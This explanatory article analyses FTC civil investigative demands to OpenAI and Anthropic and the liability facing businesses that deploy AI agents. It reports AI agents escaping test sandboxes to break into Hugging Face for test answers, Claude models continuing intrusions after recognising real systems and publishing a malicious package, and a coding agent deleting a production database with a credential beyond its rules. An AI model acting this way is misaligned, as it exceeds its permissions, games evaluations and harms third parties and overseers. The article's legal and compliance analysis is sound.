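# What the October 2026 FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic mean for businesses that use their agents

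## What the FTC demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. These demands are compulsory orders to hand over documents, answers or testimony. Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Many businesses run agents on the two companies' models. They did not receive these demands, but they still have to decide whether to change how they use agents.

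An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending email or issuing refunds, as well as producing text. For example, an online retailer with 40,000 customer records might use an agent for customer support. When a customer reports a broken kettle, the agent looks up the customer's record, judges whether the complaint qualifies for a refund, and issues one of up to $200 without an employee's involvement. The retailer is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems and data. The provider, here OpenAI or Anthropic, makes and runs the underlying model, and the retailer pays it $72,000 a year. Other deployers don't deal with a provider. They buy a finished support product from an application vendor, a company that builds on a provider's model, so the provider's customer is the vendor.

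### The test incidents

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed an intrusion into its infrastructure, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explained that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work so that it could measure their maximum ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a longer account from 26 August, states that the events did not affect customers' data or how OpenAI's products worked. That is the most important statement in the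 account for a retailer that sends customer records through OpenAI's service every day, but it relies on OpenAI's word.

On 23 July, prompted by the announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three separate incidents, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. By the time Anthropic went public on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

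Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Each exercise gave Claude a fictional target to break into, and Anthropic's written instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of the misunderstanding, the machines did have internet access, and Claude found real targets while searching for the fictional one.

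Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently once the signs of reality piled up:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four of its runs it came to recognise that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Early on, its written reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded, mistakenly, that the internet in front of it was staged.
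- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target had no connection with the exercise, and stopped.

Most of this differs from ordinary customer support work. The models were instructed to attack something, and they ran without safeguards that the commercial versions have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, which is plausible, but the company is assessing its own product. A mismatch between an agent's instructions and its actual access could also occur in ordinary business use. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but the machines were configured to give it access. A retailer would have the same problem if it told its agent to refund no more than $200 while the agent's login to the payment system allowed refunds of any size. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation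 Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not amount to an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

In September, OpenAI revealed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). The agents had taken the images from training data, which includes material that people send to the consumer editions of ChatGPT unless they opt out. Because the pictures were consumers' own, the episode is closer to what the FTC usually handles than a break-in at a technology company is. On 26 September, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents. Many of these were failed attempts, some came from tests designed to provoke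 bad behaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*).

### From the investigation to the demands

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which it did not name. A spokesperson declined to comment further, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The agency opened the investigation in the summer, Mary Cunningham reported in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and it was already under way before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The Hugging Face break-in therefore did not prompt the investigation, although the incidents gave the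 FTC more to ask about.

It remains unclear what started the investigation. Deutscher cites a New York Times report, based on a single source, that the FTC plans to examine whether the companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices and will "probably" look at whether rogue agents harmed consumers. Deutscher's own guesses include OpenAI's handling of medical records in ChatGPT and the effect of chatbots on children's mental health, which the FTC was already planning to study. If those guesses are right, much of the investigation may be unrelated to business agents.

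The demands followed two weeks later, on Wednesday 14 October. Curi (2026) broke the news on Axios the next morning in *Scoop*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, the company's safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The FTC intends to send further demands to "third party AI organizations" and to make top AI executives testify about their products.

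All of those details come from one person, whom Axios does not name. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for information about potential consumer protection violations, but would not say more. Other outlets have repeated the page count and the list of topics, but they credit Axios, so they don't independently confirm its account. The account is believable because the FTC has asked AI companies for the same kinds of material before, but businesses should keep in mind that the public has not seen the document. For example, nobody outside the agency and the two companies can say whether the questions cover the models that businesses buy or only the consumer chatbots.

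An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios, "We will engage constructively with the FTC." Stanciuc (2026) observed in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that reports up to 17 October carried no statement from Anthropic. The demands came amid other pressure on the providers. On the same Wednesday, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws over the safety of its chatbot for users, including children. A week earlier, a White House task force that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead had told AI companies to report incidents immediately.

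### What a demand is, and whom it binds

A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena, except that the agency issues it during an investigation, before any lawsuit. The FTC issues these demands under a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 57b-1. Compliance is mandatory, although news reports sometimes call the demands "requests". If a recipient refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance.

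Only the recipient has to respond to a demand. The retailer has not received one, so it has no deadline to meet and no documents to produce, and the demand does not require it to switch off its agent. The FTC sends a demand to learn whether there is a case, so sending one does not mean it has found wrongdoing. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* that many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and that the public seldom hears of one until the agency closes it or brings an action.

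If the FTC finds grounds for a case, it would most likely rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The agency could then seek money or a consent order, which is a settlement that requires a company to follow certain rules, with penalties if it breaks them. Such an order could change how a provider develops its products, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted of an earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI. The current investigation is most likely to affect the retailer in this way, through a change, months or years from now, in the service it buys.

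Reports disagree about how the FTC views METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. METR helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later hired it to review incidents involving Claude. Deutscher wrote that the FTC was expected to "scrutinize" METR, which makes it sound like a suspect, while Brinsa wrote that the FTC planned to request information from it. Brinsa's description fits the facts better, and unless the FTC says otherwise, METR is best understood as a source of information. The statute lets the FTC send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant material, whether or not it suspects them of anything, and METR holds a great deal because it has studied the incidents that the demands reportedly cover. No report identifies any alleged wrongdoing by METR.

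The unnamed "third party AI organizations" in Curi's report could include evaluators such as METR and Irregular, and possibly application vendors. The phrase seems an unlikely description of a business that only uses an agent.

### What the FTC asked OpenAI in 2023

The only public example of such a demand to an AI company is one the FTC sent to OpenAI, which the Washington Post published in partly redacted form in July 2023. At 20 pages, it was shorter than the new demands, but it was broad. It contained 49 questions and requests for 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its products had harmed people, including by generating false statements about them.

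Much of the demand concerned training data and the accuracy of ChatGPT. A fair portion, though, concerned the businesses on the other side of OpenAI's API, the connection through which a customer's own software sends work to a model. It also covered plugins, the add-ons that linked ChatGPT to outside services. The FTC asked OpenAI:

- how it had marketed its products to business customers, and what technical or organisational measures third parties had to take when they used the API or plugins, in the summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit;
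- how it oversaw those third parties, what limits it placed on their use of people's data, and how it made sure that they followed its policies, as ArentFox Schiff reported;
- how far API customers could modify its models, and what it did to stop those changes from exposing personal information;
- about every actual or attempted prompt injection attack, meaning text that makes a model disregard its instructions and follow someone else's;
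- for extensive documents, "from organizational charts to contract agreements", as the trade publication CIO Dive put it.

Suppose the retailer had been an OpenAI API customer at the time. To answer the FTC, OpenAI would have had to explain what it had promised businesses like the retailer, what it required of them and how it checked whether they complied. It might have given the FTC the retailer's contract, or a complaint from the retailer about an attack on its agent. The retailer would not have helped prepare those answers and might never have learned of them. If the retailer had bought its agent from an application vendor instead, the vendor would have been the API customer, and OpenAI's answers might not have mentioned the retailer at all.

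OpenAI's answers could also have included information about individual users. In a letter to the FTC posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), a senator objected that the demand told OpenAI "to snitch on users" who had written prompts to get around ChatGPT's filters, and called this a new form of surveillance that could chill free speech. Whether or not the objection is right, a provider's answers can reveal what its customers did.

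Lawyers see a policy in these questions. The law firm Rothwell Figg argued in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* that the FTC seemed to want to hold OpenAI accountable for what third parties did with its models as well as for its own conduct. ArentFox Schiff inferred that the agency expects AI companies to vet their business partners, bind them by contract and monitor them. If that is right, deployers can expect providers to ask more of them. But an investigator's questions are a poor guide to what the law requires, because agencies ask about many things that never appear in a complaint.

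The 2023 document is also a limited guide to the 2026 demands. The FTC had a different chair then, Lina Khan, and OpenAI's business customers mostly used its models to produce text. The FTC asked in 2023 how OpenAI supervised its API customers, and it has more reason to ask now that those customers' software can spend money and change records. This makes similar questions more likely but doesn't show that the new demands include them.

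### What commentators have told businesses

Most of the advice to companies comes from people who sell it, which gives them a reason to describe an investigation of two providers as a concern for every company that uses AI. The law firms quoted here have clients that use AI agents, and Rothwell Figg's article is labeled "Attorney Advertising". The firms may still be right, and they are the best guides available to FTC procedure.

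The 2023 demand prompted a similar discussion. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told CIO Dive that the unresolved FTC investigation added to the risks of adopting OpenAI's models. He suggested that companies be open about when they use AI, decide who is accountable for decisions made with it, and monitor the results for signs that the model is drifting from its purpose. This advice would have been sensible without an investigation, and it is better suited to an agent that issues refunds than to the chatbots of 2023.

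Cerrudo (2026) wrote in the TechRepublic article *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* that the investigation raises the question of how far companies adopting agents should trust systems that can reach sensitive information and act on their behalf. The question is fair, but the October 2026 demands will not settle it for any particular business. OpenAI and Anthropic will hand over information about their own models, tests and promises, which won't show what a retailer's agent, for example, can do with the retailer's systems.

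A week before the demands went out, Brinsa wrote about the gap between what a company writes about an AI system and what the system does when it runs. The main example is Anthropic's mistaken line about internet access. This article, too, was published in a commercial setting, on the website of SEIKOURI, a company that promotes its own AI offering there. Brinsa concedes that an instruction to a model is not advertising, but argues that a sales presentation telling a business buyer that agents run in "contained environments" might be, and that words such as "isolated" and "monitored" can become factual claims that a regulator may test. Brinsa is referring to the providers' sales material, but the retailer also makes claims of its own whenever it tells shoppers that its support agent is secure or that their data is safe with it.

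## When a business is liable for its agent and for its claims about it

A business that deploys an agent can be liable if the agent harms someone, for instance by sending one customer's record to another. It can also be liable for making false claims about the agent. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers both, and the FTC can act on a false claim even if the agent never harms anyone. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers cannot sue under it. They can bring ordinary claims such as negligence, and every state has its own consumer protection law.

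### What the FTC chair said about agents

On 25 September 2026, at a Reuters event in Austin, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that an AI agent can take the blame for harm, comparing agents with tools. When a tool does what someone told it to do, he said, "I don't think we would say, 'Oh, what do we do about the tool?'" Zweifel-Keegan, who reports the remark in the column *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, adds that Ferguson sees human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. Ferguson thinks Congress should consider new laws only if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient.

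Ferguson was speaking mostly about AI companies. He said their audit trails had shown that supposedly runaway systems were following instructions. According to Hennis's *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026), Reuters took the remarks as aimed at developers. Two publications for business readers interpreted them more broadly. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presented them as applying to businesses that use agents. Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the Washington office of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that consumer protection liability "extends to the actions of autonomous agents".

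Hennis, whose company sells AI training, explains why responsibility can easily extend from an agent's developer to the business that deploys it. Ferguson argues that whoever gave the instruction is responsible, and in a business that deploys an agent, that is often its own staff. At the retailer, a manager wrote the refund rules and an engineer created the agent's login, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic did either.

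Ferguson's speech is not law. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court holding supports what Ferguson said, and that liability in any real case will depend on the facts and on what caused the harm. The FTC is unlikely to write a new rule soon. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in February that the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rulemaking. That was before the summer's incidents, but Ferguson still preferred to rely on existing law in September.

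The objection is correct, and the retailer's lawyers should not treat the speech as a source of duties. But the retailer could still be liable, because Section 5 makes no exception for acts that a business carries out through software. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for its salespeople's false claims even though it had tried to prevent them. A court could treat an AI agent's statements to shoppers the same way, in which case instructing the agent to be truthful would not protect the retailer. A court could also decline to extend the older cases to software, because they concern people with authority to speak for a company.

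Ferguson's comparison works less well when an agent disobeys its instructions. Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem, found another credential in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but the credential allowed the deletion and the hosting platform required no confirmation.

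Ferguson's example does not settle who was at fault, because nobody told that tool to do what it did. An investigator could ask PocketOS about the credential, the platform about the missing confirmation, and Anthropic about a model that ignored its rules. If the retailer's agent refunded $2,000 against instructions, the retailer could say it had told the agent not to, but it would then face questions about the agent's permissions, meaning what its credentials technically allow it to do.

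### The two tests under Section 5

Congress defined unfairness in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC can treat an act or practice as unfair only if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The test for deception comes from a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983 and that courts have largely followed. It requires:

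- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, so that a far-fetched misreading does not count;
- materiality, which means that the point is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Neither test requires proof that the business meant to harm or mislead anyone.

Suppose a shopper writes to the retailer about a late parcel, and the agent replies with another customer's name, home address and order history. The agent's login gives it access to all 40,000 customer records, and the system doesn't check that the record the agent opens belongs to the person in the chat.

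Under the unfairness test, the FTC would focus on the practice of letting an agent open any record without checking who is asking, rather than on the single reply. The retailer's best defence is that the injury is small. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness excludes trivial and speculative harm, and ordinarily excludes emotional distress on its own. One stranger learning one address will often cause no harm, but it could be very serious if the stranger is a former partner from whom the customer is hiding. The FTC would also rely on the words "likely to cause", since the same mistake could expose any of the 40,000 customers, and under the 1980 statement a small harm to many people can be substantial.

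The rest of the test favours the FTC. Customers could not have avoided the disclosure, because they could not know or control what the agent could open. The retailer might argue that the agent gives people faster answers. That is a real benefit, but the agent could answer just as fast if it opened only the signed-in customer's record. Leaving out the check saved the retailer only some engineering time.

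Courts have accepted unfairness claims over poor data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel group after hackers had broken into its systems three times. The FTC alleged that the hackers took payment data from more than 619,000 customers and caused over $10.6 million in fraud losses. A single misdirected address is a much smaller matter, and an agency with limited staff would probably not pursue it unless it was part of a pattern.

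Deception would be easier to prove. Suppose the retailer states on its help page, "Our assistant can see only your own orders." A reasonable shopper would take that as fact, but it is false because the login can read every record. The claim is also material, since the FTC presumes that express claims are material and a shopper who knew the truth might well use the phone instead. The statement was false from the day the retailer published it, so the FTC would not need a leak to bring a case, although a leak is the most likely way for anyone to find out.

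On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems, which DiResta (2026) summarised for the law firm Holland & Knight in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. Under the proposal, incorrect outputs do not by themselves necessarily raise a Section 5 problem, but a company may deceive people if it misrepresents how likely errors are. A disclosure can correct a false impression only if it is clear and conspicuous, and one placed in the terms of service does not qualify. The proposal addresses AI companies and is not final, but a retailer that advertises "always accurate" answers should not rely on a small-print warning to correct that impression.

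Several companies may have contributed to the disclosure. Brinsa separates what an agent's developer controls (its built-in instructions and whether it asks for confirmation) from what the deployer controls (credentials, data sources and spending limits) and from what the user requests. In Brinsa's example, a user wants only a draft reply, but the agent sends private information to the wrong person. The application developer had set the agent to send without confirmation, and the deployer had connected it to customer records and outbound email. If the retailer had bought such a product from an application vendor, the FTC could ask both companies why neither had put a check in place. The retailer would still be responsible for its own share of the fault.

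### What Rytr, DoNotPay and Rite Aid mean for a deployer

Rytr sold an AI writing service whose features included generating consumer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr was giving its users the means to deceive people and that the review feature was itself an unfair service. Rytr agreed to an order barring it from offering any service that generates reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Brinsa's summary, he argued that a company selling a tool with legitimate uses is not responsible for a customer's lawbreaking unless it knew, or should have known, what that customer intended.

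Ferguson later became chair, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. According to DiResta, the FTC found that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known about users' violations. The FTC also concluded that keeping the order would burden AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review earlier AI orders for such burdens.

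The decision helps companies that supply tools but does little for the retailer, which is in the position of Rytr's customers. If the retailer used an AI writing service to invent praise for its kettles, it would be the one deceiving shoppers. The decision may even leave deployers more exposed, because a provider that neither knew nor had reason to know of a customer's unlawful use now has a strong answer when the FTC asks about that use.

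The FTC announced its case against DoNotPay on the same day as the one against Rytr, and Ferguson supported it. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The 2025 final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its product to a human lawyer without evidence. The same rule applies to a deployer's advertising. A retailer that wants to advertise that its agent handles complaints "as well as our best staff" needs to compare the two first.

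The current FTC has kept bringing cases of this kind. DiResta describes the order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed the tool was developed using a broad range of material, but the underlying model mainly suited academic writing. Workado advertised 98 per cent accuracy, but the FTC cited a test on general content in which the accuracy was 53 per cent. The case against Air AI concerned unsupported promises to entrepreneurs and small businesses about earnings and growth. Small businesses can therefore be victims in these cases. A deployer that bought an agent because of a false accuracy figure has grounds for complaint, as well as a reason not to repeat the figure.

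Rite Aid is the closest match to the retailer, because it bought its AI from others and used it on its own customers. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed people, searched them or called the police. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that this was unfair because Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, fed it poor-quality images, and did not properly train staff or track errors. One vendor's contract had expressly disclaimed any promise of accuracy. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

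The FTC treated the decision to use an untested product as Rite Aid's own conduct. This suggests that, before launch, the retailer should test the agent on the kinds of requests its customers make and count the mistakes. A disclaimer in the provider's contract makes such testing more necessary, because it means nobody else is vouching for the result.

Rite Aid settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory. The case also dates from Lina Khan's time as chair, and DiResta reports that the agency has since cut back enforcement over what AI products can do and concentrated on false statements. But Ferguson objected that the Rytr case rested on possible misuse, with no demonstrated injury. Rite Aid's customers were actually searched and accused, and they could not have avoided it. If an agent wrongly accused the retailer's customers of refund fraud and closed their accounts, the case would look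 more like Rite Aid than Rytr.

### The cost of a first violation and of breaking an order

A business that violates Section 5 for the first time usually receives an order rather than a civil penalty. The order, issued by consent or after a hearing, forbids the conduct and often adds duties such as reporting to the FTC. Administrative orders commonly last 20 years. The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction.

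The Supreme Court made it harder to get money back for consumers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), when it ruled that the agency could not use its injunction power to obtain refunds. The FTC can still seek them through another part of the Act, mainly when a company has broken a specific FTC rule or acted in a way that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies also agree to pay in settlements. DiResta reports that a media group agreed to pay $880,000 after selling an advertising service that it claimed, falsely according to the FTC, listened to people's conversations. The proposed order against Air AI carries an $18 million judgment. The Air AI complaint alleged breaches of the FTC's rules on telemarketing and business opportunities as well as of Section 5.

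A business can face civil penalties for a first violation mainly when it breaks a specific rule. For example, the FTC has had a rule against fake consumer reviews since October 2024, and a business that knowingly breaks it can face civil penalties the first time. An agent that writes product reviews in the names of invented customers would therefore cost a business more than one that gives out wrong delivery dates.

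Breaking an order is more expensive. The FTC's January 2025 inflation adjustment set the maximum at $53,088 per violation, and 16 C.F.R. 1.98 lists any later adjustment. Each day that a company continues to disobey an order counts as a separate violation. Suppose the retailer had agreed in a consent order to stop saying that its assistant sees only the shopper's own orders, and then left the sentence on one page for 30 days. At the 2025 rate the maximum would be 30 × $53,088, or about $1.6 million, which is 22 times what the retailer pays its AI provider in a year. A court could set a much lower amount.

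### Claims under state law and in private disputes

California already bars the excuse that Ferguson dislikes. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The word "used" covers deployers, so the retailer could not raise that defence if a California customer sued it there over the leaked address.

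AB 316 removes the defence that the agent did it by itself, but does not make anybody automatically liable. The customer would still have to prove both a claim, such as negligence, and the damage. The statute keeps the defendant's other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. The retailer could still argue that no reasonable business would have expected the failure, or that a defect in the application vendor's product caused it.

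Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

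The decision doesn't bind American courts or other Canadian ones, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning is easy to apply to the retailer. If its agent tells a shopper that used kettles qualify for a refund within 90 days, and the shopper buys one relying on that, the retailer may have to honour the promise or pay the difference. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue one wrong answer, but a small-claims court has to decide such complaints, and the retailer's agent could produce many of them.

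California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, centres on foreseeability, which AB 316 leaves open. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state filed it in San Francisco Superior Court under the law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state also relies on its power to stop a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea that the systems were "rogue" and argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive or deceptive actions, but still removed safeguards for testing, used a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks.

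The court has not yet tested these allegations. If the theory succeeds, it will be most useful against businesses that had their own warnings. OpenAI had its internal records and, according to the state, has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The retailer has nothing comparable, and its agent runs on a commercial model with safeguards. But a retailer that had seen its agent open the wrong customer's record in March and changed nothing would struggle to argue that the same mistake in June was unforeseeable.

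California's other main allegation is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. A business that uses OpenAI's agents and copies those assurances onto its own website would be repeating statements that a state attorney general has challenged in court.

### Why hacking law fits agents badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, is a less likely source of liability. Its best-known offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the reports on OpenAI's incidents would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But, as *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson,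 2026) explains, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at the AI companies had asked the agents to break into anything.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the current statute. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise describes the law as built around human intent and suggests that Congress may need to act. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees, arguing to Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing".

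Kajunju's point seems stronger for negligence than for hacking. A business that knows agents sometimes break into systems has good reason to take precautions, and a court could fault it for taking none. That general knowledge is different from knowing that a particular agent is inside a particular computer without permission, which is closer to what the Justice Department says it has to prove in a hacking case.

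Hacking law would not apply to the leaked address, because the agent used the retailer's own login to read the retailer's own database. It could apply if the agent, while tracing a missing parcel, found a password and used it to enter a courier's system. Prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the retailer intended this, but the courier could still sue the retailer for negligence. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Ohm listed negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices among the existing routes to liability. Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred a clearer statute.

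LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue both developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm also proposed holding both strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, when such an attack leads to death or serious injury. A hospital's scheduling agent might cause such harm, though a shop's support agent is unlikely to.

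Accounts differ on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. LaCasse writes that they announced plans for a bill with penalties for developers, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they introduced one that covers operators of agents as well as developers. The final wording would matter to the retailer because it might count as an operator. Congress does not seem close to agreement. White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members at a House hearing on 2 December indicated that existing legislation may already be adequate.

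### How to audit claims about an agent

False statements are the fastest of these risks to reduce, because a business can correct a web page the same afternoon. The FTC also currently pursues them most readily, and its October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly cover marketing materials. An audit at the retailer would take one person a few days, with help from whoever manages the agent's logins.

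1. **Collect every statement.** The help pages, advertisements and privacy policy are the obvious places. The greeting in the chat window, sales presentations and answers to business customers' security questionnaires count too. The auditor should also ask the agent what it can see and do, because its answers reach shoppers as the retailer's own statements.
2. **Split each statement into separate facts.** "Fast, private and accurate" makes three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.
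3. **Write down the evidence for each fact and its date.** The FTC expects a business to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A login setting, a test result or a payment log can serve as evidence, but a colleague's confidence in the product cannot.
4. **Mark every claim that merely repeats the provider's.** The provider may be describing its own premises, a different product or a test under other conditions. If the retailer cannot confirm the claim for its own agent, it should remove it, or attribute it to the provider and say exactly what it covers. Attribution is no cure if the retailer has reason to doubt the claim.
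5. **Keep, correct or remove the statement, and name someone to recheck it** whenever the model, the agent's instructions or its permissions change.

The retailer's list might begin like this:

| Statement | Evidence | Repeats the provider's claim? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refunds of up to $200, usually within five minutes" | Payment-system limit; refund times for the past three months | No | Keep while the log supports it |
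| "Our assistant can see only your own orders" | None; the login reads all 40,000 records | No | Remove now; restore only after changing the login |
| "Answers are 98% accurate" | The provider's score on a general test | Yes | Remove until the retailer has tested its own agent |
| "Your data is completely safe with our assistant, which runs in an isolated environment and is monitored around the clock" | The provider's brochure | Mostly | Rewrite |

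Every part of the last statement is unsupported or misleading. No evidence could show that data is "completely safe", and the retailer knows of at least one weakness, the login that opens every record. "Isolated environment" comes from the provider's description of its own servers. The retailer's agent is connected to a customer database and a payment system, so the phrase would mislead shoppers even if the provider's description is true. "Monitored around the clock" also comes from the brochure, where it refers to the provider's automatic checks for misuse of its models. At the retailer, two employees read a sample of conversations on weekdays, and nobody watches at night.

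A corrected version could read: "Our support assistant is an AI system. After you sign in, it can look up your orders and issue refunds of up to $200. It can make mistakes, and our staff review a sample of its conversations every weekday." The retailer can support each sentence with its own settings or records. Before publishing the text, though, the engineer has to restrict the agent's login to the signed-in customer's record. Otherwise the new text would still give shoppers the false impression that the assistant can see only their own orders.

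## Which duties can pass from providers to their customers

Nothing the FTC or the White House has sent to OpenAI and Anthropic binds the retailer, but a provider can pass a burden on by adding conditions to its service. An FTC consent order could lead to such conditions, but that is still speculative because neither company is under one. The White House has announced what it expects of the providers but has not made it law. Some state and EU laws apply to deployers regardless of what happens to the providers, and a few are already in force.

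### A consent order against a provider

An FTC order binds the company it names and normally also its officers, employees and agents, along with anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them who knows about the order. The FTC applies that phrase to people who help a company evade its order. Buying the company's product doesn't count as such help, so the FTC could not penalise the retailer for a breach by OpenAI or Anthropic.

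The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook shows how an order against one company can affect others. Facebook paid $5 billion over allegations that it had broken an earlier privacy order, and it accepted new rules about outside developers whose apps used its users' data. Each developer had to certify every year that it followed Facebook's terms and explain why it needed the data, and Facebook had to cut off those that did not. In 2020 Facebook turned this into an annual online form and gave developers 60 days to complete it before they risked losing access. The developers had not signed the order, and the FTC could not have fined them for ignoring the form, but they filled it in because their apps would otherwise stop working.

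The FTC had a particular reason to include developers. The scandal behind the case began with an outside app, through which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of users' data. But no report blames a business customer for this summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. An order about escaped test agents would most naturally require a provider to secure its tests, a change the retailer might never notice. An order about marketing would change the provider's advertising.

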